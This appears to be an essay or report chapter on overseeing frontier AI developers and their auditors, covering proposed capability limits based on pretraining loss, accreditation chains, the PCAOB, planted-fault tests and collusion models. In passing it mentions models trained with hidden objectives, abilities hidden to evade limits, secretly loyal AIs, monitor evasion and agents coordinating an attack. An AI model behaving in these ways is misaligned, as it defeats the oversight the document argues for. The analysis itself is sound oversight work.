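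Supporters of a "CERN for AI" have in mind the European physics laboratory near Geneva, which belongs to its member states. CERN both builds its machines and oversees their safety, a problem it has partly solved through a 2010 agreement that gives French and Swiss authorities a role in supervising its radiation safety. In 2008, it had to answer public fears that its new particle collider might destroy the Earth. Four of the five physicists who wrote the main safety report worked at CERN. Their argument was sound, since cosmic rays have produced more violent collisions for billions of years without harm, and any physicist could check it. An AI project could not publish all of its evidence, so outsiders would have to place much more trust in the people who wrote the report.

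Critics worry most about concentrated power. *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024), from the research group Forethought, concludes that centralising western AGI development would probably be bad overall because it would make it easier for a few people to seize power, while its benefits for security and for slowing the race are uncertain. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, add that seizing power has until now required the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, whom AI could replace. A leader who controlled the only advanced systems could also have them built to be secretly loyal to that leader.

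A single project would also remove some accidental checks. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on it before OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible, and rival developers regularly test one another's claims. Researchers who lose their jobs for raising concerns can currently go to a competitor, but they would risk much more by speaking up if one project employed everybody in the field.

### Limits agreed among developers

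In a 2023 post, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested that governments could set up one project for the leading efforts to join or, less drastically, that everyone could agree to limit how much AI's abilities grow each year. They wanted people to decide democratically on the limits and goals of these systems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*.

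On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman again proposed limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and anyone who wanted to pass a limit would first have to show that they had enough safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the agreement.

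Their suggested yardstick comes from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. It measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from huge amounts of text. A model reads text in small pieces called tokens, and gives each possible next token a probability. If the N tokens that actually appear had probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

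Log-perplexity is also called the pretraining loss, and lower is better. Perplexity is e raised to that number. A log-perplexity of 0.7 gives a perplexity of about 2, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. He wants a first limit to stay in force until researchers reach a concrete milestone, such as developing a successor to today's method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning.

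A measure like this is useful because progress has become so fast. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since then. But OpenAI measured this on a dataset taken from its own code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI admits the dataset is small, and that scores vary with the data and how a developer divides up text.

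How a model divides text into tokens can greatly affect its score. Suppose two models predict the same page equally well, each with log probabilities that sum to −700. One divides the page into 1,000 tokens and scores 0.7 per token. The other uses 1,400 tokens and scores 0.5, so it appears to have passed a limit that the first has only just reached. Davidmanheim warns that a simple comparison would put Anthropic at this kind of disadvantage because its models use more tokens per word. OpenAI staff replied that this is easy to adjust for, presumably by a method such as dividing by the number of characters instead.

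### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that basing a limit on loss has three drawbacks.

The most important problem with a limit on loss is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a general scale of ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

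Kaplan also thinks that developers could evade the limit with almost no drawback, by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse but its abilities do not. A limit on pretraining alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic says flawed reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents. According to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, the company also points out that developers could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

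Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of evasion. A model could be very capable without ever using the letter Z. If it gave every token containing a Z a probability of zero, its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite and it would meet any required minimum. Someone would notice that trick, but to catch subtler ones, technical auditors would have to read the training code and data. They might also need to retrain the model briefly to bring out abilities the developer had hidden.

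Larsen and colleagues still support a limit, provided that a reasonable third party adjudicates it. That is the main condition missing from the November proposal, under which the developers would set the limit, measure their own models and decide when monitoring had improved enough to go further. Pachocki himself seems to want more. In September, he called for "widely mandated safety bars", which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce (Pachocki, *An Alien Mind*, 2026).

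Kaplan would also track a finished model's general ability, its skill at evading monitors and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to the dangers people care about. They also involve more judgement than a loss score, so it would be even more important for an outsider to check them.

### When combining the roles works

The people who build a system usually understand it best. They see problems long before an outsider could and can act on a warning the same day. In March 2019 the FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all certification work itself, without delegating any to manufacturers. Delegation coincided with a very good safety record in the United States, where no airline crash killed dozens of people between February 2009 and January 2025.

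The US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, known as Naval Reactors, is probably the best example of a successful combined mandate. It designs the reactors for the Navy's ships, oversees how crews run them and regulates their safety. The Navy reports no reactor accident since the first nuclear submarine went to sea in 1955. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, the accident investigators held Naval Reactors up as an example to NASA, partly because the programme's managers looked for dissenting opinions. If nobody disagreed with a plan, managers had to argue against it themselves.

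Naval Reactors has several advantages that frontier AI lacks. The programme has no commercial competitor, and its director serves for eight years, so a missed deadline is less likely to end a career. The crews live beside the reactors, the technology changes slowly, and engineers can usually explain why a reactor behaves as it does. An AI developer's staff have early access to its systems, but that only helps if somebody acts on what they see. OpenAI's staff saw agents exchanging messages weeks before the Hugging Face attack.

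### Separate lines, budgets and appeals

An organisation that must both build and police a system can still separate the two jobs internally. A safety team should report to someone who has not promised a launch date. The US Atomic Energy Commission's 1961 reform was weak partly because the regulators now reported to the commissioners, who were still responsible for promoting nuclear power. At an AI company, a safety team could report to a board committee with no duty to increase sales. In an international project, it could report to a council of member states, as long as the officials on the council were not also responsible for the project's progress.

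The team's budget has to cover its own experiments, including the computing power for AI tests, or the team will depend on others for research, as the AEC's regulators depended on Shaw. A team that must ask the product division for chips will probably wait longest just before a launch, when the tests matter most and the division is also most in need of chips. Product managers should also have no say in the team's pay, promotion or redundancy, an area where the expert panel found a gap in Boeing's safeguards.

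An appeal route helps when a manager and a safety specialist disagree. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can file a formal "differing professional opinion", which is reviewed by a panel of people who weren't involved in the original decision. AI companies could adopt the same procedure, and a single international project would need it even more because its staff would have nowhere else to work. The rules must also settle whether a launch is delayed during an appeal, because the appeal is useless if the panel finishes its review after the launch.

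## How the checkers can be checked

Appeal panels, auditors, certifiers and regulators can all be careless or biased. Other industries have spent decades trying to keep their checkers honest, with mixed results.

### From certificate to accreditation body

Three layers of checks support Anthropic's certificate for its AI management system. Schellman audited Anthropic, and the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), an American nonprofit, accredited Schellman. Accreditation bodies from other countries evaluate ANAB, and ANAB's staff help evaluate those bodies.

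| Organisation under review | Who reviews it | What the reviewers look at | Usual interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Certifier | Policies, records and interviews with staff | One year |
| Certifier | Accreditation body | Files, auditors' qualifications and an audit in progress | Up to two years |
| Accreditation body | Staff of other accreditation bodies | Procedures and an assessment in progress | Up to four years |

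An accreditation body might discover that a certifier sent an auditor who knew nothing about AI, or sold a client advice on how to pass. It assesses certifiers of AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements, such as auditors' knowledge of AI, to the general rules for certifiers. The standard came out in July 2025, six months after Anthropic announced its certificate, so the first certifiers in this field began work without it.

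None of these layers tests the model itself, so everyone in the chain can do an honest job while the model remains dangerous.

Certifiers also pay the body that accredits them, which gives accreditors the same conflict of interest as auditors paid by the companies they audit. EU law reduces this problem by allowing each member state only one national accreditation body, which may not seek profit or compete with those of other states. In the United States, certifiers can choose among several private accreditation bodies. The European rule would suit AI better, because a certifier that can choose a lenient accreditor can in turn be lenient with developers.

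People who test frontier models have no established chain of this kind. Brundage and colleagues propose a tiered programme. A basic credential would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and auditors could add endorsements in subjects such as biosecurity or alignment. An organisation's accreditation would depend on its qualified staff and its quality controls. To ease the shortage of experts, academics could take extra training and work on audits part-time. Someone would still have to check whether auditors did the work that their credentials show they know how to do.

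### What Enron's auditor missed

American accounting once relied on peer review, much as accreditation bodies do now. The large audit firms examined one another's quality controls every three years. Deloitte reviewed Arthur Andersen in 2001 and gave it a clean report, around the time Andersen's client Enron went bankrupt after hiding large debts in outside partnerships.

Arthur Andersen had approved Enron's accounts. In 2000 it earned about $25 million from Enron for the audit and $27 million for other work, and it could have lost both fees by disputing the accounts. Its staff shredded Enron documents as investigators closed in. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and its clients left. By the time the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, little of the firm remained.

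Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002 with only three votes against. The law banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and made a committee of the client's independent directors responsible for choosing the auditor. For firms that audit public companies, it also replaced peer review with a full-time inspector, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

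The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is a private nonprofit with legal powers to write auditing standards, inspect audit firms, and fine them or bar them from auditing public companies. Public companies and brokers fund it through compulsory fees, so an audit firm cannot punish it by withholding payment. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, appoints its five members and approves its budget.

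### How the audit regulator inspects

The PCAOB inspects audit firms with more than 100 public clients every year and those with fewer every three years (Thomson Reuters, *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*, 2025). It chooses most of the audits it reviews because they look risky, and a few at random. In 2025 it reviewed 64 audits at each of the Big Four firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), which together audit about 80% of the US stock market by value (Ho and Flook, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, 2026).

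Inspectors read the auditor's working papers and question the team about difficult areas, most often revenue. They don't repeat the whole audit. A serious deficiency, which is listed in "Part I.A" of the public report, means the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence. The accounts may still have been right. For example, an auditor might forget to count the stock in a warehouse where nothing is missing.

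The firm sees a draft and has 30 days to contest it. Criticisms of its quality controls stay secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

Inspections also work better when firms don't know which audits the inspectors will choose. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG obtained confidential lists of audits due for inspection with the help of two former PCAOB employees it had hired and a third who still worked there. It used the lists to improve the paperwork for those audits, and paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

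The Big Four's combined rate of serious deficiencies has moved a good deal:

| Inspection year | Big Four audits with a serious deficiency |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

Smaller firms do worse, with 2025 rates of 34% at BDO and 33% at Grant Thornton. Inspectors also found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they selected that year, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

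These figures do not estimate the share of all audits that are bad, because inspectors seek out audits likely to have problems. The Center for Audit Quality, the profession's own body, also cautions in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that the findings are not a comprehensive assessment of a firm. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but it is right.

Research suggests that inspection improves audits. In *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (2011), Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found that more than 600 small firms stopped auditing public companies after the reform, and that these tended to be the weaker firms. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect with those in countries that refused to admit American inspectors. Auditors open to inspection were more willing to warn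 that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its controls. This is good evidence but not proof, because countries that refused inspectors may differ in other ways.

### A sudden improvement

*Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) questions the drop from 20% to 8%. It calculates that the recent trend would have led to a rate of 14% to 17%, and puts the odds that chance explains the fall at 1 in 14,000. It also finds the reports' dates odd. All four reports in 2025 had the same February date, but in 2026 two were dated May, PwC's June and EY's late July. One possible explanation is that firms had persuaded the board, or the SEC, which oversees it, to remove findings.

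The post is explicitly speculative, and there are reasons to doubt its explanation. The calculation of chance assumes that the two years' samples are comparable, but inspectors choose most audits by risk and may have chosen differently. The trend also starts in 2022, a bad year, and a rate of 8% is less surprising when compared with 12% in 2020. BDO's rate fell from 60% to 34%, so the improvement was not confined to the most powerful firms. EY, whose rate fell from 28% to 5%, credits a $1 billion investment in staff and technology.

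Outsiders can't tell whether the PCAOB drops findings when audit firms object, because the law keeps draft reports and firms' objections secret. A company's audit committee can ask its own auditor what changed between the draft and the final version, and CLS Blue Sky Blog suggests it should. The PCAOB could remove much of the doubt if the law let it publish the number of findings it dropped after a firm objected. Any body that inspects AI auditors should publish its own count from the start.

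### An inspector that depends on its government

The PCAOB is protected from financial pressure by audit firms but not from political pressure. In 2010 the Supreme Court ruled that the SEC could remove the board's members at will. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board as part of a large budget bill, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members. The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, used to work at EY.

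The PCAOB's budget has shrunk too. Its 2026 budget of $362.1 million was 9.4% below the previous year's (PCAOB, *Statement in Support of the 2026 Budget*), and its 2027 budget, subject to the SEC's approval, is lower again at $350 million (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). In August the board planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate within weeks (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

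The board also plans to inspect a firm's overall system of quality control instead of deficiencies in particular audits, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. Logothetis argues that inspectors should evaluate whether a firm's culture, risk assessment and monitoring consistently lead to good audits. A bad system can ruin hundreds of audits, so the idea has some merit. But it would make inspections resemble ISO/IEC 42001 certification, in which good procedures can hide poor results. In June the board also proposed dropping a rule that requires the largest firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate these systems (Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). If the board makes both changes, inspections will depend more on quality control systems, and fewer outsiders will evaluate them.

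### An inspector for AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a similar nonprofit for AI, an "auditor of auditors". It would set minimum standards, accredit AI auditors, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. It could also fine auditors or refer serious cases to the authorities. A government would approve its standards, but the nonprofit could pay its staff more than the civil service does, which matters because AI developers offer such high salaries.

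Inspectors could test an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access. This is close to the back-checks in Gujarat, and it would go further than the PCAOB, whose inspectors mainly review paperwork. The second auditor would need records clear enough to follow, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors write down their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see any results, as many scientists do.

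The proposal, which dates from January 2026, would prevent capture by a single government by giving several governments the power to appoint and remove board members and by drawing money from varied sources. Many members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries. The PCAOB's recent troubles strengthen the case for sharing the power to appoint and remove members, which would make it harder for one administration to replace nearly the whole board, as the SEC did. This is the most valuable protection in the proposal but also the least likely to be adopted, because it is hard to imagine the US government giving other countries a say over auditors who read American companies' secrets.

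A body with legal powers could take years to set up. In the meantime, Brundage and colleagues want companies, donors, investors and insurers to fund public reports, at least quarterly, on how much auditing the field can do and how good that auditing is. One measure would be how often auditors with the same evidence reach the same conclusion, which is worth knowing even though auditors who agree can still be wrong.

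*The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) focuses instead on how quickly fixed standards go out of date. ChatGPT, for example, gained a new underlying model and then the ability to handle images in less than a year, so an audit standard written for the first version would have covered little of the last. The paper proposes a permanent board that keeps revising audit rules with input from developers, auditors, governments and the public.

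The board would have auditors examine both the model and how the developer builds it, because tampering with training data can leave a flaw that no test of the finished model reveals. Auditors could also ask developers to predict a model's abilities before training and compare the predictions with the results. A developer whose predictions are often wrong probably doesn't understand its models well enough to promise that they are safe.

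A standards board would do little about an auditor who ignores the standards. Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron failed even though there were plenty of accounting rules to follow. If governments can afford only one new institution, it should inspect audits and revise its rules based on what it finds, as the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) was set up to do.

### Planting faults for the auditor to find

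Inspectors find it hard to judge an audit that reports no problems, because a lazy auditor may hand in the same report as a careful one. The economist David Rahman offered a solution in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012). An earlier draft (Rahman, 2010) opens with a restaurant owner, Ann, who hires Bob to check each night that the money in the till matches the bills.

If Ann pays Bob a bonus for finding a mismatch in the till, he can invent one. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he can skip the count. So Ann sometimes secretly takes money out of the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob doesn't know which kind of night it is, so he has to count the money.

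The payments must make guessing unattractive. In Rahman's more formal example, an owner secretly tells a worker to slack off some of the time and pays a monitor only for correctly reporting what the worker did. Suppose the worker slacks off one day in ten, and the owner pays $1.11 for a correct report of work and $10 for a correct report of slacking. A monitor who guesses the same thing every day earns about $1 a day on average, whether the guess is "working" (0.9 × $1.11) or "slacking" (0.1 × $10). A monitor who looks earns about $2 a day on average, minus the cost of looking, so looking earns more than guessing if it costs less than $1.

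The same reasoning applies to an AI auditor. This is a simplified illustration, not Rahman's own model. Suppose there are no real violations, but a regulator plants one in an audit with probability m. Checking properly costs the auditor c and always finds the planted violation. The auditor earns B for finding it, pays P for missing it and pays F for a false alarm.

An auditor who checks can expect mB − c. One who skips the work and reports that all is well can expect −mP, so checking is at least as good when

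m(B + P) ≥ c

An auditor who skips the work and claims to have found a violation can expect mB − (1 − m)F. Checking is at least as good as that when

(1 − m)F ≥ c

With a checking cost of $200,000, the sums depend heavily on how often the regulator plants something:

| Chance of a planted violation (m) | Smallest B + P | Smallest F |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $20 million | about $202,000 |
| 10% | $2 million | about $222,000 |
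| 50% | $400,000 | $400,000 |

The rewards or penalties must be enormous if plants are rare, but frequent plants turn the audit into an exam. Auditors can miss things even when they try. If a proper check finds the plant only half the time, then at m = 10% the minimum B + P doubles to $4 million and F must be at least about $444,000. An honest auditor would then pay the penalty for a miss fairly often, and small nonprofits might refuse the work.

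Planted tests are common in other fields. Airport security managers add images of bombs to X-ray screens, and shops hire mystery shoppers. The undercover test of medical review boards in 2009 used the same method. In 2015, undercover investigators reportedly got banned items past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts.

The safest way to test an AI auditor with planted faults is to put them in copies of records. A regulator could alter a copied log to show that a monitor was switched off for a weekend, then see whether the auditor notices. Planting a fault in a model is riskier, because a copy that was good at cyberattacks would itself be dangerous, but a harmless quirk can be used instead. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and its training data succeeded,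 and the one with only ordinary access failed. Nobody should plant a fault in a system that customers are using, and someone other than the auditor must keep a sealed list of the planted faults so that they can all be removed afterwards.

An auditor who reports a fault that wasn't planted may have found a real one, so the regulator has to investigate before it penalizes the auditor for a false alarm. The developer will also usually have to help plant the faults, and if it wants a friendly auditor to do well, it could easily tell the auditor which ones were planted. Rahman acknowledges a similar weakness in his contract, which fails if the worker tells the monitor what the owner said.

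### Two checkers and a shared blind spot

A second auditor seems a simpler remedy. If each auditor misses 20% of faults and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). But suppose that half of their misses have a common cause, so that on this half of the problem the second auditor fails whenever the first does. They will then both miss

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2² = 12%

That is three times as many. More auditors hardly help:

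| Number of auditors | Faults all of them miss, if unrelated | Faults all of them miss, if half share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 12% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.4% |
| 4 | 0.16% | about 10% |

If auditors' mistakes share a cause, adding more auditors cannot bring the figure below 10%. In AI, the most likely shared cause is reliance on evidence from the developer. If Larkfield's logs leave out a test that went wrong, every auditor who relies on the logs will miss it, however careful they are. Auditors who use the same published tests or trained at the same few organisations can also make the same mistakes.

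Larkfield would therefore get more from a second auditor who used different evidence. One auditor could read the company's logs while another compared its bills for computing power with the training runs it had disclosed. A similar check could have exposed PIP, whose invoices showed which gel it was buying.

A second auditor can make oversight worse if each relies on the other to be thorough. If each became less careful and missed 40% of faults, and half of their misses shared a cause, together they would miss 28%, compared with 20% for one diligent auditor.

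AI tools can help auditors, mostly because they can read far more than people can. An AI assistant could go through a million messages between agents and pick out the few hundred that a person should read, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that one could also summarise material too sensitive for an auditor to see. People can check some of its work easily. For instance, Claude calculated the odds for the Big Four in the CLS Blue Sky post, and the author then checked them. But an auditor who used Claude to examine Anthropic would add another shared cause of failure, because a flaw in Claude might also affect its ability to detect that flaw. A model from a different developer would be better, and auditors could plant a few faults among the documents to measure how much it misses. If it reports no problems, auditors should treat that as weak evidence that there are none, and check a random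 sample of the documents it didn't flag.

### When the checker and the checked make a deal

Everything so far assumes that the auditor and the developer do not collude against the public. Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) models this kind of collusion with an owner, a worker and a supervisor who may find evidence that the worker would like to hide. If hiding the evidence is worth more to the worker than revealing it is to the supervisor, they can both gain from a secret deal.

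Suppose an auditor's report would cost Larkfield $30 million, and the auditor would earn a $5 million bonus for publishing it. Any secret payment between those two figures to withhold the report would leave both better off. The public can prevent the deal by raising the bonus above $30 million, or by lowering what Larkfield has to lose, for example by letting it fix a fault without a large fine. A developer's payment to an auditor could be next year's contract or a job, and would probably not be cash.

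A developer and its auditor can also agree that the auditor will not look for problems. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to cover this and finds that the owner can ignore the danger if looking is cheap and likely to turn something up. Many AI audits meet neither condition. The developer and auditor can also make this kind of deal legally, by agreeing on a narrow scope. An inspector of auditors should therefore ask who chose the scope and why.

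Adding another monitor at the top only moves the problem. In *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021), each monitor in an endless chain checks whether the one before made a false accusation, and can sell its silence. The argument runs as follows:

1. To prevent a sale, a monitor's reward for exposing someone must be at least as large as the penalty that person would pay to avoid.
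2. A large reward tempts the monitor to make accusations without investigating, so the penalty for a false accusation must also be large.
3. The next monitor, who enforces that penalty, needs a larger reward still.

If an investigation detects wrongdoing 80% of the time and costs a tenth of the largest possible reward, rewards must grow by at least 2% from each monitor to the next. At that rate they double about every 35 monitors, so any budget eventually runs out. A monitor who sees that the next one has no reason to investigate honestly has no reason to do so either, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first monitor. The result assumes that monitors have no conscience and that neighbouring monitors can always strike a deal. In practice, monitors may be honest, and deals are sometimes exposed. Strulovici concludes that institutions depend on some people behaving ethically.

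The economist Leonid Hurwicz considered whether the chain of monitors could form a circle. His *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007) contrasts Juvenal's pessimism with Plato, who thought it absurd that guardians should need guarding. In Strulovici's description of the circle, B monitors A, C monitors B, and A monitors C, so there is no unmonitored person at the top.

Checkers can review one another in a circle, in which B judges A, C judges B and A judges C. The peer review of accreditation bodies works roughly like this, as did the old system among audit firms. Because each member has some power over another, all three can agree to go easy on one another. A circle is safer if its members have different interests. Three AI auditors who compete for the same clients might attack one another unfairly or avoid criticizing one another, whereas an insurer, a government institute and a consumer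 group would have fewer favors to trade.

### Checks outside the chain

Some of the earliest doubts about Enron came from outside the audit system. In March 2001, the journalist Bethany McLean asked in Fortune how exactly Enron made its money. That August, Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice-president, privately warned its chairman that accounting scandals could destroy the company. Enron then sought legal advice on the risks of dismissing an employee who complained about its accounting.

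The Sarbanes-Oxley Act made it illegal for public companies to retaliate against employees who report fraud against shareholders. Anthropic's staff gained this protection when the company went public. In 2010 Congress also offered whistleblowers 10% to 30% of any SEC penalties over $1 million that result from their information. This follows Tirole's logic, because it raises the reward for revealing evidence.

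California's SB 53 protects employees of frontier AI developers from retaliation for reporting catastrophic risks if their job involves assessing or managing serious safety risks. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for reports. The retaliation protection does not obviously cover an outside evaluator working on site, who may see just as much. A better law would protect auditors and contractors too.

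Legal protection is not enough if the company can guess who spoke. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, analyse a case in which only one person knows about the wrongdoing. If the authorities act exactly when that person complains, any action identifies the source, and the threat of retaliation will keep the source quiet. The authorities therefore have to act sometimes without a complaint, and sometimes not act on one. If a regulator visits a developer twice a year because of tips and also makes ten routine visits, each visit has only a one in six chance of being due to a tip, so the developer learns much less from it about whether someone complained.

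Courts can make people answer questions under oath. The public learned that OpenAI's safety committee had twice asked for a delay only when its chair had to testify in *Musk v. Altman*. But a court can act only if somebody with the right to sue brings a case, and it usually acts long after the harm. The women with PIP breast implants waited more than ten years for an appeal court to hold the certifier liable.

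Legislatures can demand documents without a lawsuit. A post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog argues that the secrecy of PCAOB inspections probably wouldn't bind Congress, which could ask who removed which findings. But a committee controlled by the president's party may not want to ask. Congress's former Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had ample powers over the Atomic Energy Commission and mostly used them to promote reactors.

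Publishing dissent is the easiest of these checks. Judges who disagree with a ruling publish their reasons, and AI auditors could do the same. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast was the judgement of most of the staff involved, and readers would learn a good deal from two pages by those who disagreed. The developer could redact the dissent on the same terms as the main report, but the head of the audit team should not be able to leave it out.
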